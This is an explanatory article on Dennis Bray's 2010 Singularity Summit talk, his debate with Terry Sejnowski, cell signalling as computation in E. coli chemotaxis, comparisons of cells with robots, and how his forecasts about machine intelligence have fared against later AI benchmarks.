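# Dennis Bray's 2010 Singularity Summit talk, "What Cells Can Do That Robots Can't"

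## What did Dennis Bray say at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and how was it received?

Dennis Bray, a cell biologist at the University of Cambridge, gave a talk called "What Cells Can Do That Robots Can't" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on the evening of Saturday 14 August 2010. The Summit was a yearly conference about a future in which machines become more intelligent than people. After his talk, Bray debated the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski on whether computers would soon emulate living systems realistically. Bray had co-written *Molecular Biology of the Cell* and other standard textbooks, and in his research he built computer models of how bacteria behave. A year before the Summit, he had published *Wetware*, a book about how the proteins in a cell process information.

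### The Summit and the singularity

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosted the summit. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a short account of the conference, the institute founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. About 25 people spoke each year over two days, and the audience regularly exceeded 800.

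According to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a long report from the 2010 event, John von Neumann first suggested the idea behind the summit's name in the 1950s, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge expanded on it in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kurzweil then became its leading advocate. Vinge envisaged a feedback loop in which people use technology to raise intelligence, the improved minds design better technology, that technology improves minds further, and soon nobody can foresee what comes next. He wrote in a 1993 paper that, from the human point of view, the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules". The organisers put that line at the top of their press release of 2 June, PRWeb's *The Singularity Summit* (2010).

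Kurzweil gave separate dates for these developments. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published on Edge some years before the Summit, he expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. He expected computers to pass humans in intelligence in about 2029. The Independent gives 2045 as his date for the singularity itself, the larger upheaval. An attendee who wrote about Bray's session measured the two speakers against the 2029 date.

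Biology had a large place on the programme that year. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said in the press release that the conference was shifting towards neuroscience, bioscience and what Vinge had called intelligence amplification, which means enhancing existing minds. The release lists eleven speakers but does not include Bray. Among those listed are Irene Pepperberg, who studied intelligence in African grey parrots, and Joe Tsien, who had produced smarter rats and mice by altering the molecules involved in learning. Sejnowski is also listed, and the organisers described him as believing that "we are just ten years away from being able to upload ourselves", meaning to transfer a human mind to a computer.

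### The talk

The advance programme listed Bray's talk as "Real Biology is Much More Complex than our Models" and said it would include a list of design features for a "cell computer", presumably a machine modelled on a living cell. The recording, which the institute put online in December, has the title about robots. That title also appears in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong that links to twelve of the Summit's videos. The change matters a little, since a model can fall short of a cell simply because the modellers left things out, but the claim that a robot *can't* do what a cell does needs further argument.

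Most of the written evidence about the evening comes from *Singularity*, a short blog post from the next day by a man who was in the audience. It describes both the talk and the debate. The byline on the business-technology site SmartData Collective is "StephenBaker1", very probably Stephen Baker, the journalist who wrote *The Numerati*, a 2008 book about data mining. Baker paraphrased Bray without quoting him.

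Bray spoke after about eight hours of lectures. According to Baker, he spent half an hour on a single cell, explaining how it works and what biologists have yet to discover about it. He then turned to the human brain, which has about 100 billion nerve cells (Baker's round figure). Each cell makes uncounted and poorly understood connections with others, and even the connections are modulated. Scientists had barely started to decode this network. Bray asked how we can try to model machines on something we don't understand.

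Much of this is an argument from quantity: one cell is hard, and there are a hundred billion of them. On its own, that weakens a forecast like Kurzweil's less than one might expect, because exponential growth quickly makes up for large factors. If computing power doubles every *T* years and a forecaster has underestimated the computation a brain needs by a factor *k*, the forecast slips by *T* × log₂ *k* years. With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold error delays it by about 20 years and a millionfold error by about 40. Kurzweil's 2029 would become 2049 or 2069, which is a large error but one a believer in the singularity could accept.

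The end of Bray's question is harder to answer this way. Doubling a computer's speed does not reveal which molecules in a nerve cell matter, or what they do there. If the obstacle is ignorance, the rate to extrapolate is how fast biologists learn, rather than how fast processors improve. Baker reports no estimate of that rate from Bray.

Baker also mentions no particular protein or mechanism, and no list of design features for a cell computer, so it is unclear whether Bray delivered the list. *Wetware* is evidence of what Bray thought in 2009, but only weak evidence of what he chose to show a tired audience on a Saturday night. Baker made at least one mistake, calling Bray a neuroscientist, probably because of Bray's address. *Brain vs. Machine* (Bray, 2011), an essay from the following March, gives it as Cambridge's Department of Physiology, Development and Neuroscience.

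### The debate with Sejnowski

The organisers called the debate "Will we soon realistically emulate biological systems?" Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, took the hopeful side. He showed the audience a computer simulation, set to the music of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, of a nerve cell releasing a neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across the junction, or synapse, between one nerve cell and the next.

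By Baker's account, he agreed with Bray that the complexity was daunting but still expected scientists to model the brain, because computing power was growing exponentially and learning was growing with it. The simulation was an early step. "We're taking it one step at a time," he said, adding that even incomplete models will "show us what's missing", so researchers can then look for it.

Bray, at least in Baker's paraphrase, wanted to understand first and build the machine afterwards. Sejnowski answered this directly by treating model-building as one way to reach understanding. If a simulated synapse predicts, say, how much transmitter comes out and how fast, and the measurements differ, the model lacks something. Bray could hardly object to that in principle, having spent years simulating bacteria himself. It is an open question whether the method still works for a whole brain, where a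 wrong result could have a very large number of causes.

Sejnowski (2010) had described a good example of that difficulty in the spring, in a Scientific American essay titled *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* The example was a quarrel that people in the field called the "catfight". In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, and won a major computing prize for the work. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne and had said that a human brain was possible within ten years, wrote an open letter to IBM calling Modha's paper a hoax.

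The quarrel was about how much detail a model needs. Modha's model neurons had only a cell body and simplified electrical spikes, while Markram's included the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs and the ion channels that let electric charge through its membrane. Both simulations ran far slower than a real brain and produced activity that looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like that of a waking cat's brain.

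Sejnowski gave several possible reasons for the failure. Neither simulation had senses or muscles, and both lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which creates emotional states. Neurons as simple as Modha's might also leave out something essential. The mismatch therefore showed that something was missing, as he would argue on stage in August, but not what. He suggested that the two groups compare their models directly to find out how much brain function the simple neurons lose. That seems the right experiment, though it would be much slower than waiting for faster chips.

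Sejnowski's essay is a better guide to his position than the press release, and it puts him closer to Bray than the billing did. He wrote that anyone who builds a detailed model faces a "nearly infinite" number of details, many of which nobody has yet worked out. Modha expected a supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, and Sejnowski commented that at best the result would resemble a baby's brain, "or perhaps a psychotic one". He doubted that anyone needed to build a human brain, "since we already have fully functional cats and humans", and was more interested in radio networks, cars and power grids that use principles from brains. These views are hard to reconcile with the claim that he expected people to upload themselves by 2020.

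Bray did think that brain-like devices would come once computers were powerful enough and knowledge of the brain was complete enough. Exponential growth in computing, if it continues, would meet the first condition. For the second, he pointed to new methods: wiring diagrams of whole brains, recordings from many neurons at once, and tools for switching chosen neurons on or off. He did not say how fast these methods would add to knowledge of the brain. In the debate, exponential growth in computing was taken to meet both conditions, on the assumption that this knowledge would keep pace. The two men did disagree on this point, and nothing in Baker's account suggests that either offered evidence about it.

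Kurzweil, who was not on stage for the debate, answered Bray's objection differently. In Gizmodo's *reverse engineering of human brain likely by 2020*, a news story in which Sejnowski also called the goal within reach, Kurzweil said the aim was to "understand the principle of operation of the brain", not necessarily to build a grand simulation. A principle can be simple even when the tissue that follows it is complex. If that is true of brains, most of the molecular detail in Bray's half-hour talk is irrelevant, but the principle may be hard to separate from that detail if much of the brain's computing happens inside its cells. Bray kept to his position in a later set of short pieces in *Nature* by Brooks, Bray and others, where his own piece was headed "Brain emulation requires cells".

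### Reactions in 2010

Few people wrote about the talk, and Baker was the most sympathetic of them. Listening to Bray, he came to think that however much complexity scientists unravel, they will always find more, and he doubted that they would find the missing pieces by 2029.

Baker then raised his own doubt, about whether the brain is the right model for a computer at all. Early aviators studied birds, but the machine that finally flew was very unlike a bird, and the jet that had carried Baker from Newark propelled itself more like an octopus than an eagle. Sejnowski had also used aeroplanes, in the opening lines of his essay, as an example of what engineers can build once physicists have worked out some part of nature. Baker used them to show how little a machine need resemble the animal that inspired it. If he is right, Bray's question is a problem only for people who want to build intelligence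 by copying the brain. Bray seems to have held a similar view, since in his essay of the following March he found "every reason to be optimistic" about machines performing human mental functions.

Other bloggers were less enthusiastic. Singularity Hub, a news site about fast-moving technology, complained that nobody at the Summit, including Bray, had directly challenged the idea of accelerating technology. Baker's evidence suggests this was fair. Bray argued that the goal was distant and poorly understood, but he did not address the growth curves, which Sejnowski brought up.

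The Independent found scepticism about the timetable in conversation with the Summit's speakers. Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist in London and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the paper that he did not believe in the singularity and that "we're so far away from that". Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general artificial intelligence, would not have been amazed by any date from 2015 to 2100.

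The technology blog Next Big Future gave the talk a separate post and ranked it among the weaker ones of the weekend. Other coverage hardly mentioned Bray. The Independent's report, which runs to several thousand words and profiles eight futurists, leaves him out. Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010) has extracts from four articles, none of which mentions him, and links to a live blog that covered the conference session by session. Under the LessWrong list of videos, commenters complained that the camera kept missing the slides and that the player would not work. One called Hassabis's talk the best, but nobody mentioned Bray's.

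The complexity of the brain did provoke a public argument that month, centred on Kurzweil. He had told the Summit that "we are only two decades from fully modelling and simulating the human brain". Gizmodo's headline gave the date as 2020, while another headline, picked out by Fight Aging!, gave 2030, which fits his words. The biologist PZ Myers replied to a press summary of Kurzweil's talk, Kurzweil responded, and Myers answered back. By 23 August other bloggers were also debating how complex the brain is and how soon anyone could reverse-engineer it, as in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

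## What can a living cell do that a robot cannot?

Bray (2009) made his fullest comparison of cells and machines in *Wetware*, a book published a year before the Summit. He asked how an amoeba, a single cell with no nerves, can hunt prey, respond to light and smells, and carry out long sequences of movements. He answered that the chemistry inside the cell is a form of computation. Some proteins act as switches, and linked switches form circuits that let the cell sense its surroundings, remember them for a while and act.

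If cells compute, however, they are more like robots in that respect. Bray found the differences largely in how a cell gets its circuits and keeps them working.

### Proteins as switches

Bray had set out the main idea in a 1995 review article for *Nature*, *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*. He argued that the main job of many proteins is to carry and process information, rather than to build structures or convert food. Such a protein has an input, such as the concentration of a molecule that binds to it, and an output, its own activity. In a simple enzyme, the output rises smoothly with the input and then levels off. In a protein made of several interacting parts, the output can rise steeply over a narrow range of inputs, like a switch.

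Cells often flip these switches by attaching a phosphate group to the protein. Enzymes called kinases attach the phosphates, and phosphatases remove them. Suppose a protein has two phosphate sites, each filled by a different kinase. If the protein works only when both sites are filled, it behaves like an AND gate in a computer, and if one is enough, it behaves like an OR gate. The output of one protein can be the input of the next. Bray cited a formal analysis in which chemical cycles of this kind can together form a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The analysis concerns what chemistry could do and is not evidence that any cell does it.

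Real proteins are more complex than logic gates. Glycogen synthase, which makes a storage sugar in liver and muscle, has at least ten phosphate sites, and six or more kinases act on them, so it combines many signals into one response. CaM kinase II, which is abundant in the brain, phosphorylates itself. Once it carries enough phosphate, it stays active even after the calcium that activated it is gone, so it stores a record of a past event.

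Signals in these circuits also travel without wires, carried by molecules that drift about until they bump into the right partner. A small molecule can reach any part of a mammalian cell in about a tenth of a second, but proteins take longer. Ideker (2009), a bioengineer who reviewed *Wetware* for the journal *Cell*, compared the drifting molecules to mobile phone masts, which broadcast to whatever is in range.

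In 1995 Bray could name only a few circuits that biologists understood well enough to predict their behavior with numbers. The best example was the one the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to find food.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It alternates between runs, which are fairly straight, and tumbles, which leave it pointing in a random new direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it can tumble less often while conditions are improving, and this is enough to carry it the right way on average. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis. The fast part of the circuit works like this:

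1. An attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The binding makes CheA, a kinase attached to the inner ends of the receptors, less active.
3. CheA therefore passes fewer phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, while another protein, CheZ, keeps stripping phosphates off.
4. Phosphorylated CheY normally drifts to the motors that turn the flagella and makes them reverse, which causes a tumble. Now there is less of it, so the bacterium tumbles less and swims on.

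The signal gets from receptor to motor in less than a tenth of a second. With nothing else in the circuit, a bacterium in a rich broth would hardly ever turn, and it could not detect a further rise in attractant. A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, up to four on each, and these make CheA more active again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Over several seconds the tumbling returns to its usual rate, although the attractant is still there.

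It returns to almost exactly the same rate whatever the concentration. Sherry, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Ultrasensitivity Amplifies Signals in E. coli without Finely-Tuned Allosteric Interactions*, use the standard explanation, in which CheR works only on receptors whose kinase is inactive and CheB only on those whose kinase is active. If *A* is the fraction of active kinases and *m* the average number of methyl groups, then

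d*m*/d*t* = *k*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *A*) − *k*<sub>B</sub>*A*

where *k*<sub>R</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub> are the rates of the two enzymes. The methyl groups stop changing only when *A* = *k*<sub>R</sub>/(*k*<sub>R</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>). The concentration of attractant does not appear in that expression, so the activity settles at the same level in thin broth and in thick, provided the receptors do not run out of methyl sites.

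The delay gives the bacterium a memory. The number of methyl groups reflects the concentration over the last few seconds, the binding reflects the current concentration, and the activity of CheA depends on the difference. At a typical speed of 20 micrometres a second, a bacterium swims about 60 micrometres in three seconds, so it is comparing places some 30 body lengths apart.

### Why the receptors sit in clusters

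*E. coli* responds to very small relative changes in concentration, and its receptors would not be sensitive enough to do this if they acted independently. They are packed together, mostly at the ends of the cell. To explain this sensitivity, Bray, Matthew Levin and Carl Morton-Firth proposed in 1998 that a receptor that binds an attractant also affects its neighbours, so that one molecule changes the signal from many receptors. The next year Thomas Duke and Bray modelled the cluster as a lattice, using mathematics that physicists use for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the atoms beside it.

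A simpler model treats *N* receptors as a team that switches on or off together. The fraction of active receptors is then

*A* = 1/(1 + exp(*N* × *d*))

where *d* is the energy by which the attractant favours the "off" state, per receptor, in units of *kT*, the typical energy of thermal motion. Before the attractant arrives, *d* = 0 and *A* = 0.5. Now let *d* rise to 0.1, which in the middle of the receptors' working range corresponds to about 10% more attractant. For a single receptor, activity falls from 0.5 to 0.475. For a team of ten it falls to 0.269, a response about nine times larger.

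A larger team is more sensitive but responds over a narrower range. A team of 100 would respond to *d* = 0.01 as strongly as the team of ten does to 0.1, but at *d* = 0.1 it would already be almost completely off and could not respond to any further rise. A large team would therefore be of little use to the bacterium without adaptation by methylation, which moves the team back to the steep part of its curve at each new background concentration.

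Frank, Piñas and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of clustering directly in *Networked Chemoreceptors Benefit Bacterial Chemotaxis Performance*. They made a strain of *E. coli* whose signalling units still worked but could not join into a network. Cells with networked receptors were about ten times more sensitive to attractants than this strain and still adapted over a wide range. This is good evidence that clustering amplifies the signal, as Bray had proposed. The number ten in the example above was chosen for convenience, so its agreement with this result does not test the formula.

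Researchers still dispute how it does so. Sherry and colleagues call this pathway "perhaps the best understood biological circuit", but describe three findings that they say no earlier model explains together: activity in single cells fluctuates enormously, attractant binding shows much less amplification than kinase activity does, and amplification drops when a mutation keeps the signalling units apart.

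In their own model, amplification occurs between neighbouring kinases rather than between receptors. An active kinase can switch on an inactive neighbour, and an inactive one can switch off an active neighbour, using energy from ATP, the cell's fuel. The receptors control only which of these changes are possible. Kinases also switch spontaneously, at a fraction *k* of the rate at which switching spreads between neighbours. When *k* is small, the steepest slope of the response is 1/(8*k*), so rare spontaneous switching is enough to produce high gain, though it also slows the response. In the older lattice models, evolution had to tune the coupling between receptors to a precise strength.

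Biologists are still working out where this circuit's amplification comes from, 31 years after Bray picked it as one they understood. That supports his point at the Summit about how much remains unknown in a single cell. Models can still be useful without this knowledge, since the older ones accurately predict the circuit's average response.

### Can robots do the same?

A robot can now follow a temperature gradient, much as a cell follows a chemical gradient in chemotaxis. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes robots measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, about the size of a paramecium. Each has light-powered circuits, a thermometer, a processor and roughly 500 bits of memory. Its program compares the current temperature with the previous reading. If the temperature has fallen, the robot moves in an arc; if it has risen,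 the robot turns on the spot. When the researchers cooled one side of the bath, a robot moved in an arc until it reached a warmer region. When they reversed the gradient, it travelled back.

The robot makes the same comparison over time as *E. coli* and costs less than a cent. It still has over three million times the bacterium's volume and moves at only 3 to 5 micrometres a second. But in principle, both cells and robots can sense, remember and act on the result.

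Bray thought machines lacked most of the other features of living cells. Cells build and repair themselves, reproduce, rebuild their own circuits with experience, and have been shaped by natural selection.

**Growth and repair.** Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues made the most direct attempt to give robots these abilities in *Robot Metabolism* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*. They required that a robot grow without help from any machine except robots made of the same parts, and that it take in only energy and robot parts. They built their robots from Truss Links, motorised bars 28 centimetres long that can lengthen by half and have magnets at both ends. Six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined up, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds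 faster on a downhill slope. In another test, a robot dropped a link with a dead battery and replaced it with a fresh one.

Columbia Engineering, the team's school, described these robots as able to "grow" and "heal", but a human operator controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts at the tetrahedron, and the first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, links moving at random never formed a tetrahedron. The team concluded that longer trials would eventually produce one, so that the links could grow even by acting randomly. Zero successes in 2,000 runs is compatible with a chance of up to about 0.15% per run, but also with a chance so small that nobody would ever see it happen.

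The larger gap is in the parts. Wyder and colleagues compare their modules, called Truss Links, to the 20 amino acids from which cells build proteins. An amino acid has a few dozen atoms at most, and a cell uses amino acids to make the machinery that assembles them. A Truss Link already has motors, batteries and a controller, its materials cost over $200, and no arrangement of Truss Links can make another. The robot therefore grows by attaching finished parts rather than by making its own from simpler materials, as a cell does.

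Engineers have also worked on materials that repair themselves. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes liquid-metal tendon modules and heat-responsive grippers that recover their function after damage. A cell goes further by constantly replacing its parts, whether or not they have failed. Ideker highlighted a suggestion in *Wetware* that, through such replacement, a cluster of proteins could hold a memory for longer than any one of its proteins lasts.

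**Reproduction.** Simple self-copying robots existed before Bray's book. Ideker pointed to a 2005 paper by Victor Zykov and colleagues, whose robot assembled a copy of itself from cubes, and wondered how Bray would account for such machines. The answer is probably the same as for the Truss Links, since the robot did not make the cubes. *Robotic Budding* (2026) returns to physical self-reproduction with robots built from identical modules.

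Chemists have come closer to building something that reproduces as a cell does. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reported on SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living chemicals, including a fatty membrane and a small genome. According to Henderson (2026), in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch*, SpudCell grows, copies its genome and divides, and its variants compete with one another. Adamala said this proves that growth and replication need no "mysterious magical spark".

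However, SpudCell needs a lot of outside help and fails after about five generations. In *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, Youmshajekian (2026) traces the likely cause to the ribosome, the structure that reads genetic instructions and makes proteins from them. This problem is basic because a cell that reproduces fully must also make new ribosomes, which are themselves partly protein. In *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, Saey (2026) rejects the claim that SpudCell is alive. SpudCell makes it hard to argue that people could never build something that reproduces as a cell does. It is much weaker evidence about robots, because its makers used the same kinds of material as a cell.

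The claim that a cell's circuits change with experience is harder to judge, partly because chemotaxis is a poor example. Methylation changes how strongly the receptors signal, but the circuit stays the same. CaM kinase II is a better example, since biologists think it helps make lasting changes at synapses. For single cells, Bray argued that an amoeba's behaviour is too complicated to be entirely hard-wired, so there must be some learning. But according to Ideker, Bray also stressed that very simple fixed rules can produce complex behaviour, citing Pac-Man and robotic vacuum cleaners among other examples. If so, complicated behaviour alone is weak evidence of learning.

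Machines do learn, but usually by changing numbers in software while the chip stays the same. Lassiter's microrobots can run a new program, but a person has to write it and send it to them in flashes of light. A cell constantly makes and destroys the proteins in its circuits, so the distinction between program and hardware hardly applies to it. Bray's claim is true of physical circuits but not of learning in general.

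Cells have a history of natural selection that robots lack. Bray wrote that a cell's circuits "contain, implicitly, the probability of certain life-changing events", in a passage quoted in *Dennis Bray's "Wetware"* (2019), a blog post about the book. The few seconds of memory in *E. coli* are an example. Bacteria that remembered for too long or too short a time presumably left fewer descendants, so no bacterium has to work out how long to remember.

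Engineers can imitate the process. In the 1995 paper, Bray described a simulation he and Steven Lay had made of a circuit with two identical receptors and a target protein. The program changed the circuit's seven rate constants at random and kept any change that brought the circuit's response closer to a chosen curve. It always reached the same kind of solution, in which one receptor bound the attractant tightly and switched the target on, while the other bound it weakly and only occupied the target. A robot's designers could select its circuits in the same way, but they would have far less time than evolution had and would have to choose the goal themselves.

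A cell's history is also not an ability, since an exact copy of a bacterium, if anyone could make one, would find food just as well without ancestors. The history matters more for explaining why cells are so hard to copy. Bray raised the possibility that their chemistry is a "historical ragbag of ad hoc interactions", which would make it about as predictable as the weather.

### Is a cell really a computer?

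Reviewers mostly liked *Wetware*. The geneticist Martinez Arias (2012), in *What does a cell know and how does it know it*, thought that graduate students in cell biology should have to read it. New Scientist's *Wetware by Dennis Bray* (2009) stated the thesis without any qualification: "Living cells are chemical computers." (Kurzweil's website carried a summary of that review.)

The main objection is that calling a cell a computer may be only a metaphor. A blog review, also titled *Wetware*, raises the question of whether the computer is simply the familiar machine of our time, as clockwork was in Descartes' day. Gitterman notes in *Wetware. A computer in every cell* that early computer engineers borrowed words such as "memory" from the nervous system, so biologists who call a cell a computer are partly reusing terms that came from biology.

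In 1995, Bray was more careful than the book's subtitle, *A Computer in Every Living Cell*, suggests. He thought it "inappropriate" to compare proteins that build structures or produce movement to computing devices. He thought it equally wrong to call the proteins of the chemotaxis pathway mere catalysts, because their main job is to process information. But he preferred to compare even these proteins to nerve cells rather than computing devices, and he added that this comparison was also artificial.

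At least one operation in a cell maps rigorously onto an operation in an electronic computer, that of copying a bit. NWO-I's *Computational power of cells* (2017) describes how the physicists Thomas Ouldridge and Pieter Rein ten Wolde showed this for the way a cell passes a signal inwards. A receptor is either bound or unbound, which is one bit, and the cell copies that bit into a second protein, which either carries a phosphate or does not.

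"Computation" seems a fair description of chemotaxis. Biologists can identify the circuit's input, its output and the quantity it calculates, which is roughly the rate of change of a concentration, and they can measure how well it does so. The word is not essential, since the formula for receptor teams comes from statistical physics and a biologist could use it without mentioning computers. Nobody can write down what a whole cell computes, and the word is much closer to a metaphor when applied at that scale. Martinez Arias defended it by saying that a cell is not hardware "in the human sense". That is true, but calling a cell a computer becomes less informative the more the cell differs from human hardware.

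Ideker accepted the comparison but questioned some of the evidence. Bray had said that a cell's networks tolerate damage, citing the finding that most genes can be removed, one at a time, without noticeably slowing the cell's growth. Ideker answered that the cells had looked robust partly because those experiments grew them in rich food. Later work had found that most genes do matter, each under the particular stress for which it evolved.

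Bray's description of cells that sense and remember also led some readers to wonder whether he thought them conscious. He denied it in the preface, writing that single cells are "not sentient or aware in the same way that we are". Ideker focused on the qualifier "in the same way that we are". He reads Bray as treating awareness as a matter of degree, and as crediting an amoeba with an internal model of its surroundings and so with a primitive sense of self. The preface allows that reading, though an internal model can be very simple if a few methyl groups on a receptor count as one. Reber, Baluska and Miller go much further in *The Sentient Cell* and place the foundations of consciousness in cells. Nothing in the chemotaxis circuit requires that conclusion. No one supposes that a microrobot with 500 bits of memory feels warmth, though it makes much the same comparison as the circuit does.

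## Did Bray say that human-level machines were far off?

Bray didn't believe that machines could become intelligent only by copying brains, and over the next two years he wrote something close to the opposite. If that were the only way, it would make sense to summarize his Summit talk as people usually do, as saying that human-level machines were further off than singularity advocates claim. Baker's post on SmartData Collective can be read this way. He called Bray "the skeptic" and went on to doubt Kurzweil's date of 2029.

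Bray separated two questions in his March 2011 essay and again in *Brain Versus Machine* (Bray, 2012), a longer chapter for the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. He called this a tactic familiar to molecular biologists. The functional question is how far machines can do what human minds do, and the structural question is how closely a machine's insides resemble a brain. Bray was pessimistic about the structural question but optimistic about the functional one. Only the functional question matters for a forecast of human-level machines, because a machine can beat people at chess without containing anything like a brain.

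### What he forecast

In the essay, Bray agreed that intelligent machines "could be capable of at least reproducing human performance", and he expected this "in any specified intellectual task within a decade". His one exception was sentience, because nobody knew how to give it to a machine. He repeated the forecast in the chapter in nearly the same words. The decade ended in March 2021 counting from the essay, or in 2022 counting from the chapter, at least seven years before Kurzweil's date.

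The two men were predicting different things, though. Bray claimed that for any intellectual task someone names, engineers could build a machine that does it. That is a much weaker claim than saying they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single program that can do whatever people can do intellectually. Bray seems to have meant the weaker claim, since his examples were chess computers, spy planes and car-assembling robots, each designed for a single job. He gave no date for AGI.

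His main evidence was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson handled puns, jokes and cultural allusions, and Bray wondered whether Alan Turing could have picked the machine out from a printed transcript. Given such progress, he thought it would be "rash to declare that any particular function is permanently beyond reach". He then gave the ten-year forecast, introducing it with "In other words".

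But a function can stay out of reach for 80 years without being out of reach permanently. Bray also gave no reason to prefer ten years to thirty. He may have taken the ten-year figure from Henry Markram, whose promise to build a human brain in that time is the chapter's epigraph.

Bray was just as positive in the 2012 set of short pieces in *Nature* that opens with Brooks's *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*. If the aim is machines that are "ever more intelligent and dexterous", he wrote, "we should use circuits of copper and silicon". He recommended other materials only to people who want to reproduce the human brain. He had ended the 2011 essay by suggesting that if evolutionary progress was passing from humans to machines, as many people believed, detailed models of the brain might become a side issue.

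### His reservations

Bray also listed things that machines could not yet do. Conversation was still a problem, despite Watson, and so was human-level vision. He said it would be "some time" before a robot played a good game of tennis or cooked a gourmet dinner from scratch. A robot that could walk, talk, recognise faces and find prime numbers all at once was "even further away".

Most of this is consistent with the forecast. Tennis and cooking are largely physical, so a forecast about intellectual tasks does not cover them. The forecast includes conversation and vision, but Bray's remarks about those described the present. Multitasking falls outside the forecast if "any specified task" means one task at a time.

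One sentence near the end of the chapter is harder to reconcile with it. Bray wrote that unless engineers add an element of natural selection to the design of machines, it is "unlikely they will ever compete directly with living brains". If machines can match people at any intellectual task, it is not clear how they would fail to compete with brains.

The passage around that sentence suggests that Bray was writing about drive. Organisms act because they need to survive and reproduce, while Watson had never had to compete with similar machines for survival. The studio audience laughed at Watson's oddly precise bet of $6,435. A programmer could have taught it to bet in round numbers in five minutes, but nobody knew how to make it mind being laughed at. On this reading, machines will match our performance without wanting anything for themselves, which is compatible with the forecast.

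However, Bray went further in his closing summary, writing that multitasking and flexible interaction with the world may also need hardware closer to that of cells and a development process resembling natural selection. This is a claim about performance, and later machines provide evidence on it.

### How the forecast turned out

The table scores each item at Bray's deadline and again in December 2026.

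| Item | 2021–22 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any specified intellectual task | No | Nearly, but not reliably |
| Conversation | Only at the very end of 2022 | Yes |
| Human-level vision | No | Good on one try, unreliable over several |
| A good game of tennis | No | Probably not |
| A gourmet dinner from scratch | No | Probably not |
| Several things at once | No | Partly |

**Conversation.** Machines became good at conversation about when Bray expected. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the main breakthrough to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. This large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, could translate or answer trivia questions without special training for either. OpenAI then turned such a model into ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Computers that can hold a long conversation on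 almost any subject are now common.

**Intellectual tasks in general.** The forecast as a whole failed at its deadline. Three years later, in early 2025, researchers released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines. OpenAI's o1 answered 8% of them correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and GPT-4o 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

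The test was biased against the machines because its makers threw out any question that a leading model could already answer. That makes it a poor measure of average ability, but it is still a fair test of Bray's forecast, because he said *any* task, and a single counterexample refutes a claim about all tasks. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

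In mathematics, machines have gone well past Bray's standard of "at least reproducing human performance". In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The generalised hypothesis includes as a special case the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way.

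The same models make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 such questions and gave them to 18 models. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers counted a success only if a model was right every time, over repeated tries and four close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

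Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a person or machine that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

Whether these results count against Bray depends on how one reads his phrase "could be capable". The top five models got every question right at least once in four tries, so they have the capability. But someone trusted with a task has to be right nearly every time, and the models are not yet that reliable.

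Vision is the weakest of the intellectual items. Antikythera's *Ourselves* recounts that in 2018 researchers found they could reliably trick the image-recognition networks of the time into bizarre mistakes. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Bray was therefore right to single out vision, and he would have been more accurate had he excluded it from the ten years.

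Bray gave no date for robots that could play tennis or cook, and his forecast of "some time" was sensible. At his deadline, the important work in robotics had hardly begun. Lee puts robotics' "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model trained on text and images that produces a robot's movements directly.

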